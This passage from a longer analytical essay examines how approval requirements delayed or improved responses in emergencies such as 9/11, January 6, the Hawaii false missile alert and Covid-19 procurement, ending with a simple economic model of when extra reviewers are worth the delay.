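False alarms can do serious damage. On April 21, 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus program mistook an essential part of Windows XP for a virus and quarantined it, causing computers around the world to crash or restart repeatedly. Some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and turned away emergency patients who did not have traumatic injuries. Because the program had permission to act on every machine at once, it repeated the mistake thousands of times before anyone could review it. A second approver would have helped if they had tested the update before its release, but not if they had been asked to approve the quarantine on each computer.

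People with advance permission can also stop too much. At Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, an employee found a ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. on May 7, 2021. Staff had standing authority to stop work for safety, and a control-room supervisor used it. By 6:10 all 5,500 miles of pipeline were shut down, according to the Senate testimony of Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive. The pipeline stayed shut until May 12, and filling stations across the Southeast ran out of gasoline. Investigators found no sign that the intruders had reached the systems that control the pipeline. Blount defended the decision, since nobody could have known that at 5 a.m. But a supervisor with a narrower power, such as cutting the link between the office network and the controls, might have given the company time to find out with much less disruption.

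Whether to isolate before asking depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, D the extra harm from waiting for approval if it is, and C the harm of isolating a machine by mistake. Acting at once is better when

p × D > (1 − p) × C.

In a 2023 survey by Vectra, which sells detection software, security analysts judged 83% of their alerts to be false. If the other 17% are real, acting before getting approval is worthwhile when waiting during a real attack would do more than about five times as much damage as acting on a false alarm. Acting on a false alarm on an office laptop wastes a few hours of one person's work, and an intruder's foothold can easily do more than five times that much damage. On a machine that runs a ventilator or a pipeline, the same mistake could kill someone or interrupt a region's fuel supply, so the alarm would need to be far more reliable.

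C also depends on how quickly the reviewer responds. Isolating a laptop disrupts work only a little if someone reconnects it after ten minutes, but much more if it stays isolated over a weekend because nobody is on duty. Even when the software acts first, people still need to respond quickly, because a long queue of machines waiting for release would delay reconnection instead of isolation.

Governments can apply the same idea to a whole class of machines. US law lets the Department of Homeland Security order civilian agencies to take emergency security measures. On December 13, 2020, the day news broke of a Russian intrusion through SolarWinds network software, the department's cybersecurity agency ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected products by noon the next day. This one order replaced separate decisions in dozens of agencies, but the intruders had already been inside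 some of those networks for months.

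## Not knowing who may approve: September 11, January 6 and the Hawaii missile alert

Everyone who waited for Secretary Noem's signature at FEMA knew whose approval they needed. In other emergencies, people don't know who can approve an action, and they lose time asking someone who can't or waiting for permission they already have. Official inquiries have reconstructed three such emergencies almost minute by minute: the hijackings of September 11, 2001, the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and a false missile alert in Hawaii in January 2018.

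### September 11: nine minutes of warning

When hijackers took over four airliners on September 11, the response required two agencies to work together. The FAA directs civilian air traffic, and NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command, defends the airspace. Under the rules then in force, a controller who suspected a hijacking told a supervisor, and the report went up through management to a hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters. The coordinator asked the Pentagon's command center for a fighter escort, the command center asked the office of the Secretary of Defense, and an approved order went down NORAD's chain of command. The 9/11 Commission found that these rules assumed there would be time for these steps. They also assumed that the fighters would only follow the plane, since shooting it down required an order from the president or the secretary of defense.

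Nobody completed this chain for any of the four planes. When the first, American 11, was hijacked, the FAA's control center in Boston skipped the chain and phoned NORAD's northeastern sector directly. The sector's commander asked his general for permission to launch two fighters from Cape Cod, and the general recalled answering, "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later". The fighters got the order at 8:46 and were in the air at 8:53.

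| Flight | What the military learned, and when | Crash | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:38: hijacked | 8:46, World Trade Center | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 9:03: hijacked | 9:03, World Trade Center | None |
| American 77 | 9:34: missing; 9:36: an unidentified plane is near the White House | 9:37, Pentagon | A minute or two, about the unidentified plane |
| United 93 | 10:07: hijacked | 10:03, a field in Pennsylvania | None |

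Instant approval would not have saved the first three planes or the people in the buildings. If the general had given the order at 8:38 and the pilots had needed the same seven minutes to take off, they would have left Cape Cod at 8:45, less than two minutes before American 11 hit a tower 153 miles away. The pilots also had no target, because the hijackers had switched off the transponder, the device that identifies a plane to controllers. For the next two planes, the military received no request to approve until it was too late.

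The escalation chain inside the FAA did slow the news. At about 8:55 a manager in New York tried to tell the regional managers about a second hijacking, but they were discussing a hijacked plane, presumably the first one, and refused to be disturbed. Controllers in Indianapolis told their regional office at 9:09 that they had lost American 77, and the regional office told headquarters at 9:24. A direct call to the military at 9:09 would have given it 28 minutes' warning, but the controllers thought the plane had crashed and were looking for it to the west while it flew east.

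### The request that nobody made

The FAA's response to United 93 is the clearest case of hesitation. FAA headquarters learned of the hijacking at 9:34. At 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighter jets and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The FAA's national command center in Virginia told them that people well above them had to make that decision. At 9:49 the command center raised the question with headquarters again. The person who answered said, "Oh, God, I don't know", and that everybody had just left the room. At 9:53 two senior officials were still discussing whether to request fighters. No one at headquarters had asked for military help by 10:03, when the plane crashed after the passengers fought back.

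The same command center had acted without waiting on other matters. At 9:25, while executives at headquarters discussed whether to stop all takeoffs nationwide, it ordered the stop. At 9:42 its operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every plane in the country to land, which nobody had ever done before, and about 4,500 aircraft landed safely. The staff may have waited to call in fighters because the procedure assigned that task to someone else, whereas directing planes was their ordinary work.

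If Cleveland had phoned the military at 9:36, as Boston had done an hour earlier, NORAD would have had at least 37 minutes before United 93 could have reached Washington. Fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia were already in the air, flying out over the ocean because their order had not included a target. They would probably have had time to find the plane but would still have needed permission to shoot.

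### The order that stopped short of the pilots

Vice President Dick Cheney gave that permission between 10:10 and 10:15, from a shelter under the White House. He said President Bush had already agreed by phone. The Commission found no written record of that call, although the records are incomplete. Joshua Bolten, a White House aide, suggested calling the president to confirm, and the call took two minutes. This second approval probably caused no delay, since an officer was passing the order to the Pentagon in the meantime.

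Relaying the order took much longer than deciding on it. It reached the northeastern sector by instant message at 10:31, but the sector's officers did not pass it to the pilots over Washington and New York because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. Just after 10:10, the officers had explicitly told the Langley pilots that they were not cleared to shoot. At 10:39, Cheney assured Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order.

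The Commission estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. NORAD officials maintained that they would have shot it down, but the Commission doubted this because the order reached the sector at least eight minutes after 10:23. Because the passengers revolted, the late order harmed nobody that morning. Its speed cost was still very high when judged by the risk at the time, as with the dam at Oroville, because the hijackers were heading for the Capitol or the White House. Faster permission alone might not have been enough, because the sector also did not know where the plane was.

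A faster order could also have killed innocent people. At about 10:30 the shelter received a report of another hijacked plane, five to ten miles away, and Cheney again gave permission to shoot, but the aircraft was a medical helicopter. Starting at 10:38, other fighters took off from Andrews Air Force Base, just outside Washington, at the request of the Secret Service. Their general left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. Neither the president nor the vice president knew about these fighters, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters did. Two groups of armed fighters were therefore over the capital under different rules, with the Andrews group nearly free to fire as it chose while the other had no permission to fire.

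### January 6: two sets of approvers

On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump broke into the Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. The Capitol Police wanted help from the D.C. National Guard, which answers to the president instead of a governor. Trump had delegated his authority over the Guard to the Pentagon. The police chief, Steven Sund, also needed consent from the Capitol Police Board. Its voting members were the House and Senate sergeants at arms, who are the chambers' chief security officers, and the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after the buildings.

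The main official account of the military's part is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Defense's Role, Responsibilities, and Actions* (2021). The table combines times from that review, Senate testimony and the Pentagon's first timeline.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:09 | Sund asks the sergeants at arms for the Guard, by his account; Paul Irving, the House sergeant at arms, does not recall it |
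| 1:49 | Sund phones General William Walker, the Guard's commander, who alerts the Army's leaders |
| 2:10 | Sund receives the Board's approval |
| 2:13 | Rioters enter the building |
| About 2:30 | Police, city officials and Army generals discuss the request by phone |
| 3:04 | Christopher Miller, the acting defense secretary, approves mobilizing the whole D.C. Guard |
| 4:32 | Miller approves the plan to send it to the Capitol |
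| 4:35 | Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy passes the order to Walker, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General; Walker denies it |
| 5:08 | Walker receives the order, by his account |
| 5:20 | About 150 Guard members arrive, by Walker's account; the Pentagon's timeline has 5:40 |

Axios' *Congress votes to let Capitol Police chief request National Guard help* (2021) quotes a Senate report's finding that the Board's members "did not appear to be fully familiar" with the legal requirements for requesting the Guard. If Sund's memory is right, he waited an hour for their approval. But he called Walker without waiting for it, so the request was also moving through the Pentagon for the last 21 minutes of that hour. The Board delayed the request by at most about 40 minutes, unless the lack of its approval also made the Army hesitate.

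On the 2:30 call, the people asking for troops were talking to officers who could not approve the request. Walker and several others remembered General Walter Piatt, a senior Army staff officer, advising against sending soldiers to the Capitol because of how it would look. Piatt later testified that he had no authority to approve or refuse the request. McCarthy, who did have a say in the decision, had gone to see Miller.

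### Why the Guard needed so much permission

The Pentagon had tightened its controls on the Guard that week. In June 2020 the government had drawn severe criticism for using troops during racial justice protests in Washington, where a Guard helicopter hovered low over a crowd. By January 2021 some people feared that Trump would use the military to stay in office. On January 4 Miller barred the Guard from carrying weapons or wearing helmets and body armor without his personal approval. The next day McCarthy ruled that only he could decide to use Walker's 40-person quick reaction force, and he required a plan before it could move. Walker told senators that he needed approval even to move Guard members from one traffic post to another.

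He also testified that without these limits he would have sent troops immediately, which the military's immediate response authority might have allowed. The formal approval chain had been much the same in June 2020, but approvals came quickly then because McCarthy was often with him at the Guard's armory, whereas on January 6 they were in different buildings.

### Who lost the three hours

By Walker's account, the order arrived 3 hours and 19 minutes after Sund's call. Miller gave his first approval 75 minutes after the call and his second 88 minutes later, and the order took another 36 minutes to arrive.

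Nobody was refusing permission during the middle period. The House January 6th Select Committee concluded in 2022 that the Pentagon's civilian leaders had probably misunderstood each other. Miller, the defense secretary, thought his approval at 3:04 was enough to send the Guard, while McCarthy thought he still had to produce a plan and went across the city to police headquarters to work on one. By the committee's account, this misunderstanding kept the troops waiting for up to an hour and a half. The committee found no evidence that anyone had delayed the Guard on purpose.

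Other inquiries disagree about the cause. The DoD Office of Inspector General judged that Pentagon officials had acted appropriately and not delayed the response. Earlier in 2021, the Senate committees had reported that the Pentagon and the Guard had conflicting records of who authorized what, and that nobody could explain why the Guard set out only after 5:00.

Guard officers were angrier. Matthews (2021), who was Walker's lawyer on January 6, accused the inspector general in *The Harder Right* of making false and misleading statements. He also accused two Army generals, including Piatt, of lying to Congress about the 2:30 call. The Committee on House Administration (2024) later reported that witnesses denied making statements the inspector general had attributed to them.

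In March 2026 the Select Subcommittee to Investigate the Remaining Questions Surrounding January 6, 2021 (2026) asked a new inspector general to reopen the matter. It blames the January restrictions for "command paralysis" and complains that nobody has produced tangible evidence that McCarthy's plan existed. It also disputes the phone calls to Walker at 3:05 and 4:35. McCarthy testified that one of his staff had made them, but Walker's testimony did not confirm them. The subcommittee's Republican leaders want to discredit the earlier House committee, which Democrats led, but both committees agree that the Pentagon's leaders lost a lot of time after learning that the Capitol needed help.

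The dispute over the 4:35 call also affects how to classify the delay. If the order reached Walker then, the relay took three minutes and the next half hour was mobilization time. If it reached him at 5:08, that half hour was authorization delay. Walker says his troops were already on buses, which fits their arrival at 5:20. Army officials said that Guard members on traffic duty first had to return to the armory, change into riot gear and get a new mission. Both accounts may be true of different parts of the afternoon.

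Immediate approval at 1:49 would probably not have kept the rioters out, since they entered 24 minutes later and most of the Guard members on duty were spread around the city. But if McCarthy had treated the 3:04 approval as an order to go, the Guard might have arrived by 4:00, when police were still fighting at the west entrance. By 5:20 most of the violence was over. About 140 officers were injured that day, but no inquiry has established how many of them would have escaped injury if help had come sooner. Walker thought 150 Guard members could have helped push back the crowd.

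### The chief may now ask alone

The *Capitol Police Emergency Assistance Act of 2021* lets the police chief request help from the Guard or federal law enforcement without the Board's prior approval, which was previously required. The chief must determine that the help is necessary to prevent a significant disruption of government and public order at the Capitol. The Board may revoke the request after consulting congressional leaders.

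After the Senate passed the bill she had introduced with Roy Blunt, Senator Amy Klobuchar said that police officers had been left alone while their chief was delayed in getting approval, Axios reported. That is true, but the law addresses the smaller part of the delay. If it had been in force on January 6, Sund could have made his formal request to Walker at 1:09 instead of phoning him at 1:49. If the Pentagon had then taken just as long to respond, the Guard would have arrived at about 4:40.

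At the end of 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin took over urgent decisions about the D.C. Guard, which removed the Army secretary from the approval sequence. With one civilian deciding, a misunderstanding like the one between Miller and McCarthy is less likely. But the new arrangement depends more on reaching the defense secretary, as the larger deployments after Katrina did.

### Hawaii: easy to start, hard to correct

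The D.C. Guard needed many people's permission to start, but in Hawaii on January 13, 2018, one person could send an alert that an entire agency then had trouble correcting. The state's emergency management agency was running a missile drill during a shift change. MPR News (2018) reported that the drill message wrongly included the words "This is not a drill" and that one employee believed it. At 8:07 a.m., that employee sent phones and broadcasters across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile.

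The agency did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. A second approver would almost certainly have stopped this false alert. Colleagues in the same room who heard the same message told investigators they had understood it was a drill, and asking one of them would have taken seconds. State officials expected a missile from North Korea to take about 20 minutes to arrive, so the delay from requiring a second approver would have been small in a real attack.

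Staff noticed the mistake almost at once, and by 8:10 the agency had confirmed with the military that there was no missile. At 8:12 it canceled the alert, which stopped further transmissions but did not notify people who had already received it. The Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* found that the first official correction on social media came at 8:20. The correction through the alert system came 38 minutes after the false alert, long after a real missile would have landed.

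Staff were slow to correct the false alert partly because they believed they needed FEMA's permission. The state agency's spokesman, Richard Rapoza, told the Washington Post that the agency had standing permission from FEMA to send a missile alert but not to send a notice that it was false. Staff had to "double back and work with FEMA", he said. FEMA replied that the state had not needed its approval, in which case staff had waited for it unnecessarily.

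That belief probably accounts for only a small part of the 38 minutes. In the regulator's timeline, the consultation with FEMA began at about 8:30 and ended within a few minutes. The staff had already spent much of the time working out what kind of message to send, and a supervisor then took about 15 minutes to write and send the correction. Next TV's *FCC* reports that the agency had no plan for correcting a false alarm. Crowded networks kept officials from reaching each other, and calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's phone lines, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

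The missing plan and the doubt about permission may have had the same cause. The state had thought carefully about who could send a warning and had obtained permission for it in advance, but nobody seems to have treated the correction as a separate act that also needed a message, clear authority and someone responsible for it. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, a regulator's testimony to senators, McGinnis (2018) said that the slow correction made the panic worse.

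There is a case for caution before sending a correction, because a mistaken all-clear during a real attack would bring people out of shelter. But the check with the military, which met that need, was finished three minutes after the alert, so the other 35 minutes of delay added no safety. Afterwards the agency began requiring two people to send an alert and prepared a correction that staff could send within seconds.

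## Buying tests, vaccines and equipment in a pandemic

In the Covid-19 pandemic, laboratories and government buyers waited weeks or months for permission to use a test or sign a contract, compared with the minutes or hours people waited for a decision on January 6 and in Hawaii. Several governments relaxed or dropped their usual approvals partway through, so the pandemic offers evidence of how much delay some of those approvals had caused and what they had prevented.

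### American laboratories in February 2020

US laboratories had long designed tests for their own patients without seeking approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. On February 4, 2020, the health secretary declared that the new coronavirus justified emergency authorizations, which let the FDA permit unapproved tests quickly. The FDA then expected laboratories to get such an authorization before using their own tests, so the emergency added an approval they did not normally need. The table compares the American dates with South Korea's, most of which Reuters reported that March.

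| Date in 2020 | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | | Health officials ask about 20 companies to develop tests |
| February 4 | The FDA authorizes a test designed by the CDC, the federal public health agency | Regulators approve the first company's test |
| February 12 | The CDC announces that its kits are faulty in some state laboratories | Regulators approve a second test |
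| February 24 | Public health laboratories ask the FDA to let them use their own tests | |
| February 26 | Laboratories may use the CDC kits without the faulty component | |
| February 29 | The FDA lets qualified laboratories use their own tests before it has authorized them | |

The United States and South Korea authorized their first tests on the same day, so a slow first approval can't explain why South Korea pulled ahead in testing. The United States fell behind because the one permitted test failed in many laboratories and nobody had permission to use another. South Korea also required approval, under an emergency procedure it had created after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, a related virus. But its officials had approached many companies when the country had only four known cases, and they kept checking the tests' accuracy after approving them. If one company's test had failed, laboratories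 could soon have switched to another.

The FDA changed its policy five days after the public laboratories asked, but 17 days after the CDC admitted the fault. The longer figure better reflects the delay for laboratories that already had a working test. Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington, told reporters that he had emailed an application in February and then learned that the FDA also wanted a copy by post. The FDA was the only approver, so the 17 days are evidence about the delay caused by requiring any approval, not the extra delay caused by requiring several.

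Epidemics grow exponentially, so tests in those weeks could have prevented more infections than the same tests later. But the FDA's rule was only one of the obstacles to testing. American laboratories were short of swabs and chemicals, and the CDC's criteria had excluded many patients. In mid-March, more than two weeks after the FDA relaxed its rule, Reuters counted about 60,000 tests in the United States and more than 290,000 people tested in South Korea, which has less than a sixth of the population.

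The health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, found in *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) that the FDA had misjudged how well the CDC's first COVID-19 test worked, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA’s authorization process hindered COVID-19 tests in 2020*. Better information would have given the FDA a reason to relax its authorization rule sooner.

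In relaxing its authorization requirements, the FDA made "calculated decisions" to increase the supply of tests, sometimes by accepting lower accuracy, according to MedTech Dive's summary of the same review. On March 16 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without authorization. Many proved inaccurate, and on May 4 it went back to requiring companies to apply for authorization. Meanwhile, developers were sending it a record number of applications, often of low quality, so good tests probably waited behind unusable ones.

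### Protective equipment without competition

The British government removed a much larger check, open competition, for which public bodies must normally allow 40 to 65 days. In *Module 5 Report*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings on procurement, Hallett (2026) reports that the health department awarded all of its roughly 400 contracts for protective equipment without competition. Between March and June 2020 it bought £8.6 billion of masks, gowns and other items this way. Few of the offers it accepted would have lasted through a competition, because prices moved so fast that officials generally stopped treating an offer as credible after two weeks.

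Buying remained slow even without competition. The department divided the work into eight steps, each with its own team, and each team had to finish with an offer before the next could start, so even good offers took weeks. The health secretary then appealed publicly for suppliers, although officials had warned against doing so without a system for sorting the replies, and about 25,000 offers arrived in 15 weeks. On one day in May, officials were assessing 6,063 offers, negotiating 371 and awarding contracts for three. British buyers in China had to wait for approval from London and lost equipment to other countries.

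A team called UK Make did better while keeping all eight steps. It assigned each British manufacturer to a single team that handled the whole process, and the first aprons arrived 25 days after UK Make was formed. Fewer handovers were only part of the reason. Aprons are also simple to make, and UK Make chose its own manufacturers instead of sorting through unsolicited offers. The department reorganized the rest of its buying in a similar way in July, after the worst of the shortage. Hallett thinks officials could also have run several of the checks at the same time.

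From March to May 2020, offers that came through ministers, members of Parliament and senior officials went into a faster "High Priority Lane", where staff aimed to contact the supplier within 24 hours. Of the 430 suppliers in the lane, 13% won contracts, compared with 1% of the 15,194 others. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, had found in November 2020 that about one in ten suppliers in the lane won contracts, compared with fewer than one in a hundred outside it.

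The department's incomplete data suggest that the lane's offers were worse than others, although officials who worked on it told the inquiry they were better. Only 11% of the lane's contracts were with manufacturers rather than middlemen, compared with 28% of other contracts, and its average prices were higher. By 2023, checks had confirmed quality problems in about 18% of the lane's contracts and 7% of the rest.

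Nobody has published how many days the VIP lane saved, but some of that time was saved by delaying other suppliers' offers. Of the roughly 508 officials, 38 worked on the lane, including some of the most experienced. According to an internal update in April 2020, VIP cases were obstructing better offers from larger manufacturers. Hallett found no evidence of corruption in the final decisions, but she found that suppliers with connections received favorable treatment. The High Court ruled the lane unlawful in 2022.

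The UK government eventually wrote off £9.9 billion of unused protective equipment, about 70% of what the health department and its supply company had spent. Skipping competition does not seem to explain this loss alone, since Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also awarded contracts directly and reported write-offs of between 2% and 5% of their spending. Hallett warns that the four governments' figures are hard to compare, though differences in accounting are unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

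A better explanation for the waste is that nobody in London knew how much equipment English hospitals already had. Buyers at first assumed the hospitals had none and set high targets to be safe. Hallett accepts that buying too much was better than buying too little. Fraud cost an estimated £256 million, less than 3% of the write-off, so stricter checks on suppliers would have saved little of the money.

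The Treasury still had to approve spending, but this did little to limit the waste. Its ministers often had to approve large sums with hardly any time or data. In December 2020 and January 2021, the Treasury refused requests for retrospective approval that included £13 billion for protective equipment. The refusals created irregularities in the department's accounts but came too late to stop the purchases. Retrospective review is useful only if the reviewer can still undo the action or change what happens next.

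Treasury approval did delay coronavirus testing. Dido Harding, who led the testing program, told the inquiry that limits on what the program could spend without Treasury approval had caused capacity problems in the autumn of 2020. That July, the program had asked for £1.12 billion to expand its laboratories. Hallett found that officials had made decisions one after another that they could have made at the same time. But the official who drafted the request blamed ministers for repeatedly changing the target number of tests, and one of the approvers complained of having less than a day to consider the request.

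### One vaccine buyer for 27 countries

British buyers needed approval only from within their own government, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, needed the member states' agreement before it could buy vaccines for them. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022), the Commission began looking at possible vaccines in late April 2020 without a mandate from the states. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands formed their own alliance in May and had a deal with AstraZeneca by June 13. Five days later the Commission took over on behalf of all 27 states. Britain had launched its vaccine taskforce in April, and the United States its own program on May 15.

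A steering board with one representative from each state oversaw the purchases. A negotiating team drawn from seven states and the Commission did the bargaining. Each of the early contracts went through the same sequence:

1. The steering board approved talks with a manufacturer.
2. The negotiators and the manufacturer agreed on a non-binding outline of the price, volume, liability and delivery schedule.
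3. The Commission invited a formal tender, which the manufacturer returned after about ten days on average.
4. The two sides negotiated the contract, and the steering board approved the draft.
5. The Commission endorsed the contract, and each state had five days to opt in or out before the Commission signed.

The tender was close to a formality, because in the first nine contracts it added nothing to the major terms already in the outline. Going by the dates of the Commission's announcements, it took seven weeks to get from the outline to an approved contract with Sanofi/GSK, nine with Pfizer/BioNTech and 13 with Moderna. The same 27 states had to agree each time, so the number of approvers can't explain why Moderna took almost twice as long as Sanofi, but it may explain part of the seven weeks that even the quickest contract took.

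In March 2021 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, took the negotiating team's place in the early talks on the largest contract, and negotiated the outline of a deal with Pfizer/BioNTech for up to 1.8 billion doses. The remaining steps still took 40 days, from April 9, when the steering board heard the terms, to May 19. The Commission gave the auditors no records of the early talks, so it is unknown whether they went faster. In May 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to give a journalist access to von der Leyen's text messages with Pfizer's chief executive.

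### Why the doses came late

By the end of March 2021, 46% of people in Britain and 33% in the United States had received a first vaccine dose, but only 13% in the EU. Critics blamed the EU's slowness in agreeing contracts. The table gives the dates of the main contracts. The British months come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* and government announcements, and the American months come from announcements alone.

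| Vaccine | EU | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | August 27, 2020 | August 28, 2020 | May 2020 (first award) |
| Pfizer/BioNTech | November 2020 | October 2020, after a preliminary deal in July | July 2020 |
| Moderna | December 2020 | November 2020 | August 2020 |

All three governments had signed with Pfizer before any of their regulators authorized its vaccine, so late signatures did not delay the first injections. The British regulator authorized it on December 2, the American on December 11 and the European on December 21, and vaccinations began within a week in each place. The EU's 18-day lag behind Britain in December therefore came from its regulator's later decision.

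Signing late could still have put the EU further back in the queue for later deliveries. The AstraZeneca contracts are the best test, because the EU signed a day before Britain, so signing later than Britain can't explain any of the shortfall in deliveries. In the first quarter of 2021 the company delivered 30 million of the 120 million doses it had agreed to supply to the EU. The missing 90 million could have given a first dose to another 20% of the EU's population, more than half of the gap with Britain in first doses.

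Signing dates explain even less about when countries began using Moderna's vaccine. The EU signed after Britain but began using the vaccine in January 2021, whereas Britain started in April, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*. The EU had agreed on an outline with Moderna in August 2020, which may have mattered more to its place in the queue than the final contract. The UK Vaccine Taskforce had also prioritized Pfizer because it expected Moderna to deliver to Britain up to four months after Pfizer.

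Contract terms explain some of AstraZeneca's shortfall. Britain had negotiated priority access in four of its five contracts, while none of the EU's eight advance contracts explicitly gave it priority. A Brussels court ruled in June 2021 that AstraZeneca had intentionally breached its contract by not using two factories, one Dutch and one British, to supply the EU, a decision that gave Britain priority. The United States instead used the law to put its manufacturers' orders for materials ahead of other customers' orders. A priority clause only changes who is supplied first, so if the EU had won one, some of its missing doses would have come out of Britain's supply.

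Manufacturing capacity was the more basic limit. The vaccine suppliers AstraZeneca and Janssen had each delivered only a third of their agreed doses by the end of June 2021. The EU's negotiators had not examined the companies' production networks, and the Commission did not set up a group to deal with manufacturing problems until February 2021. Britain had committed £302 million to manufacturing capacity by November 2020, and American officials worked inside most of the companies' plants.

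The timing of the EU's signatures and the limits on factory output were partly linked causes of slow vaccination. The European Court of Auditors found that companies expanded production largely in response to contracts with the EU and other customers, so earlier EU money might have meant more doses in the spring. This is the strongest argument that the EU's approvals slowed vaccination, though it applies more to the late start in June than to the final signatures.

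Britain's lead also came partly from delaying second doses for up to 12 weeks so more people could get a first one. By the end of March it had fully vaccinated 6.7% of its population, barely ahead of the EU (5.4%) and well behind the United States (19.2%), according to the European Court of Auditors.

### What a month was worth

*Market Design to Accelerate COVID-19 Vaccine Supply* (Castillo and colleagues, *Science*, 2021) estimated the global value of vaccine factory capacity, counting both health and economic losses. Capacity to vaccinate three billion people a year was worth $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 per person vaccinated. Adding capacity for another billion people a year would complete vaccination more than four months sooner. That was worth a further $576 to $989 for each person the added capacity could vaccinate in a year, when governments were paying $6 to $40 per person. Dividing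 the total gain by four months gives a value of up to about $140 to $250 billion for each month saved.

They therefore advised governments to contract for capacity instead of doses. A manufacturer can fill an order for doses by putting the buyer at the back of the queue, but an order for capacity requires it to build that capacity. The speed of vaccination also depends on how quickly doses are given out. *Clinical outcomes and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccination in South Africa* modeled four epidemic scenarios and found that, in all of them, vaccinating 300,000 people a day with enough vaccine for 40% of the population prevented more deaths than vaccinating 150,000 a day with enough for 67%.

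A rough calculation for the EU shows how much of such a loss could be due to approvals. Suppose that a delay moves the whole vaccination campaign back by a month. Suppose also that the disease would kill 2,000 people a day without vaccines, somewhat fewer than the EU was reporting in early 2021, and that the finished campaign prevents 80% of those deaths. On any given day, the late campaign protects only as many people as the punctual one had protected a month earlier. Added up over the whole campaign, the lost protection equals one month at the final level, whatever the pace:

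2,000 × 30 × 0.8 = 48,000 deaths,

or 1,600 for each day of delay. The calculation assumes that the daily death rate without vaccines stays constant, and it ignores any infections that vaccination prevents. If governments had kept people at home for an extra month instead, much of the cost would have been in lost work and schooling.

The Pfizer contract offers a rough estimate of how much delay came from approvals. About 200 days passed between the Commission's first look at vaccines in late April 2020 and its approval of that contract on November 11. The Commission had no mandate to buy for about 52 of those days, and the states' opt-in period took another five. Together these make up 29% of the time, or about a third if the ten-day tender is included. If approvals also caused 29% of the month's delay, they account for about nine days and 14,000 deaths.

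That figure holds only if each day's delay in signing postponed every dose by a day, which the AstraZeneca and Moderna deliveries make hard to believe. If ten days' delay in signing postponed deliveries by one day, the approvals would account for about 1,400 deaths. The 29% is also uncertain. Some of the months of negotiation may have been spent getting the states to agree with each other, which the steering board's brief minutes would not show. On the other hand, the Commission used part of the 52 days to study the market, and a single buyer would have had to do the same.

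## What extra approvals prevent, and whether concentrated power acts better

The vaccine calculation included only the losses from delaying good purchases, but approvers also stop bad ones. Economists have a simple model of this trade-off, and several studies have tested whether governments with fewer checks do better in emergencies.

### Two reviewers and two rules

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models organizations whose members all want the same thing but make mistakes. Proposals are either good or bad, and each reviewer is more likely to approve a good one than a bad one. In the paper's hierarchy, every level must approve a proposal, and each level sees only what the level below has passed. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and a proposal that one reviewer rejects can still go to another. In a committee, members review a proposal at the same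 time, and it is accepted if enough of them approve.

Suppose each reviewer passes 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, and reviewers make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two must approve | 0.9² = 81% | 0.2² = 4% |
| Either of two is enough | 1 − 0.1² = 99% | 1 − 0.8² = 36% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 10% |

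Requiring a second signature stops four-fifths of the bad proposals that a single reviewer would have let through, and a tenth of the good ones. To see when that is worth it, let α be the share of proposals that are good, G the benefit of a good action and B the harm of a bad one. Requiring both signatures beats having one reviewer when

(1 − α) × B × (0.20 − 0.04) > α × G × (0.90 − 0.81).

If half of all proposals are good, B must be more than about 0.56 times G. If 90% are good, B must be more than five times G. Requests for food and helicopters after Katrina were mostly sensible, and a mistaken one mainly wasted money, so the case for requiring many signatures was weak. The case is stronger for missile alerts, because real attacks are so rare that nearly every alert would be false, as Hawaii's was.

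Requiring approval from any two of three reviewers does better than one reviewer on both counts, though three people have to read each proposal. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the model, found that a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy is usually not the best available rule.

### When waiting changes the choice

Sah and Stiglitz mostly leave time out of the model. In a short extension, they assume that delay reduces the value of every accepted project in proportion to the length of the review sequence. The hierarchy then loses the most, the polyarchy less, and the committee the least.

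To add delay to the example, suppose that waiting for the second reviewer reduces the benefit of a good action but not the harm of a bad one. The table shows which rule is best for different values of B/G when half of all proposals are good and the reviewers decide in turn.

| Benefit lost while the second reviewer decides | Either is enough | One reviewer | Both must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 0.56 | Never | Above 0.56 |
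| 10% | Below 0.51 | 0.51 to 1.07 | Above 1.07 |
| 50% | Below 0.28 | 0.28 to 3.1 | Above 3.1 |

If a second review causes no delay, a single reviewer is never the best choice, because a second opinion always helps either to block bad actions or to approve good ones. As waiting does more harm, a single reviewer is best in more cases, and requiring a second approval remains worthwhile only where a mistake would do much more harm than a correct action would do good. If waiting destroys the whole benefit, forbidding the action is better than requiring both approvals, because every good action would come too late and a few bad ones would still get through.

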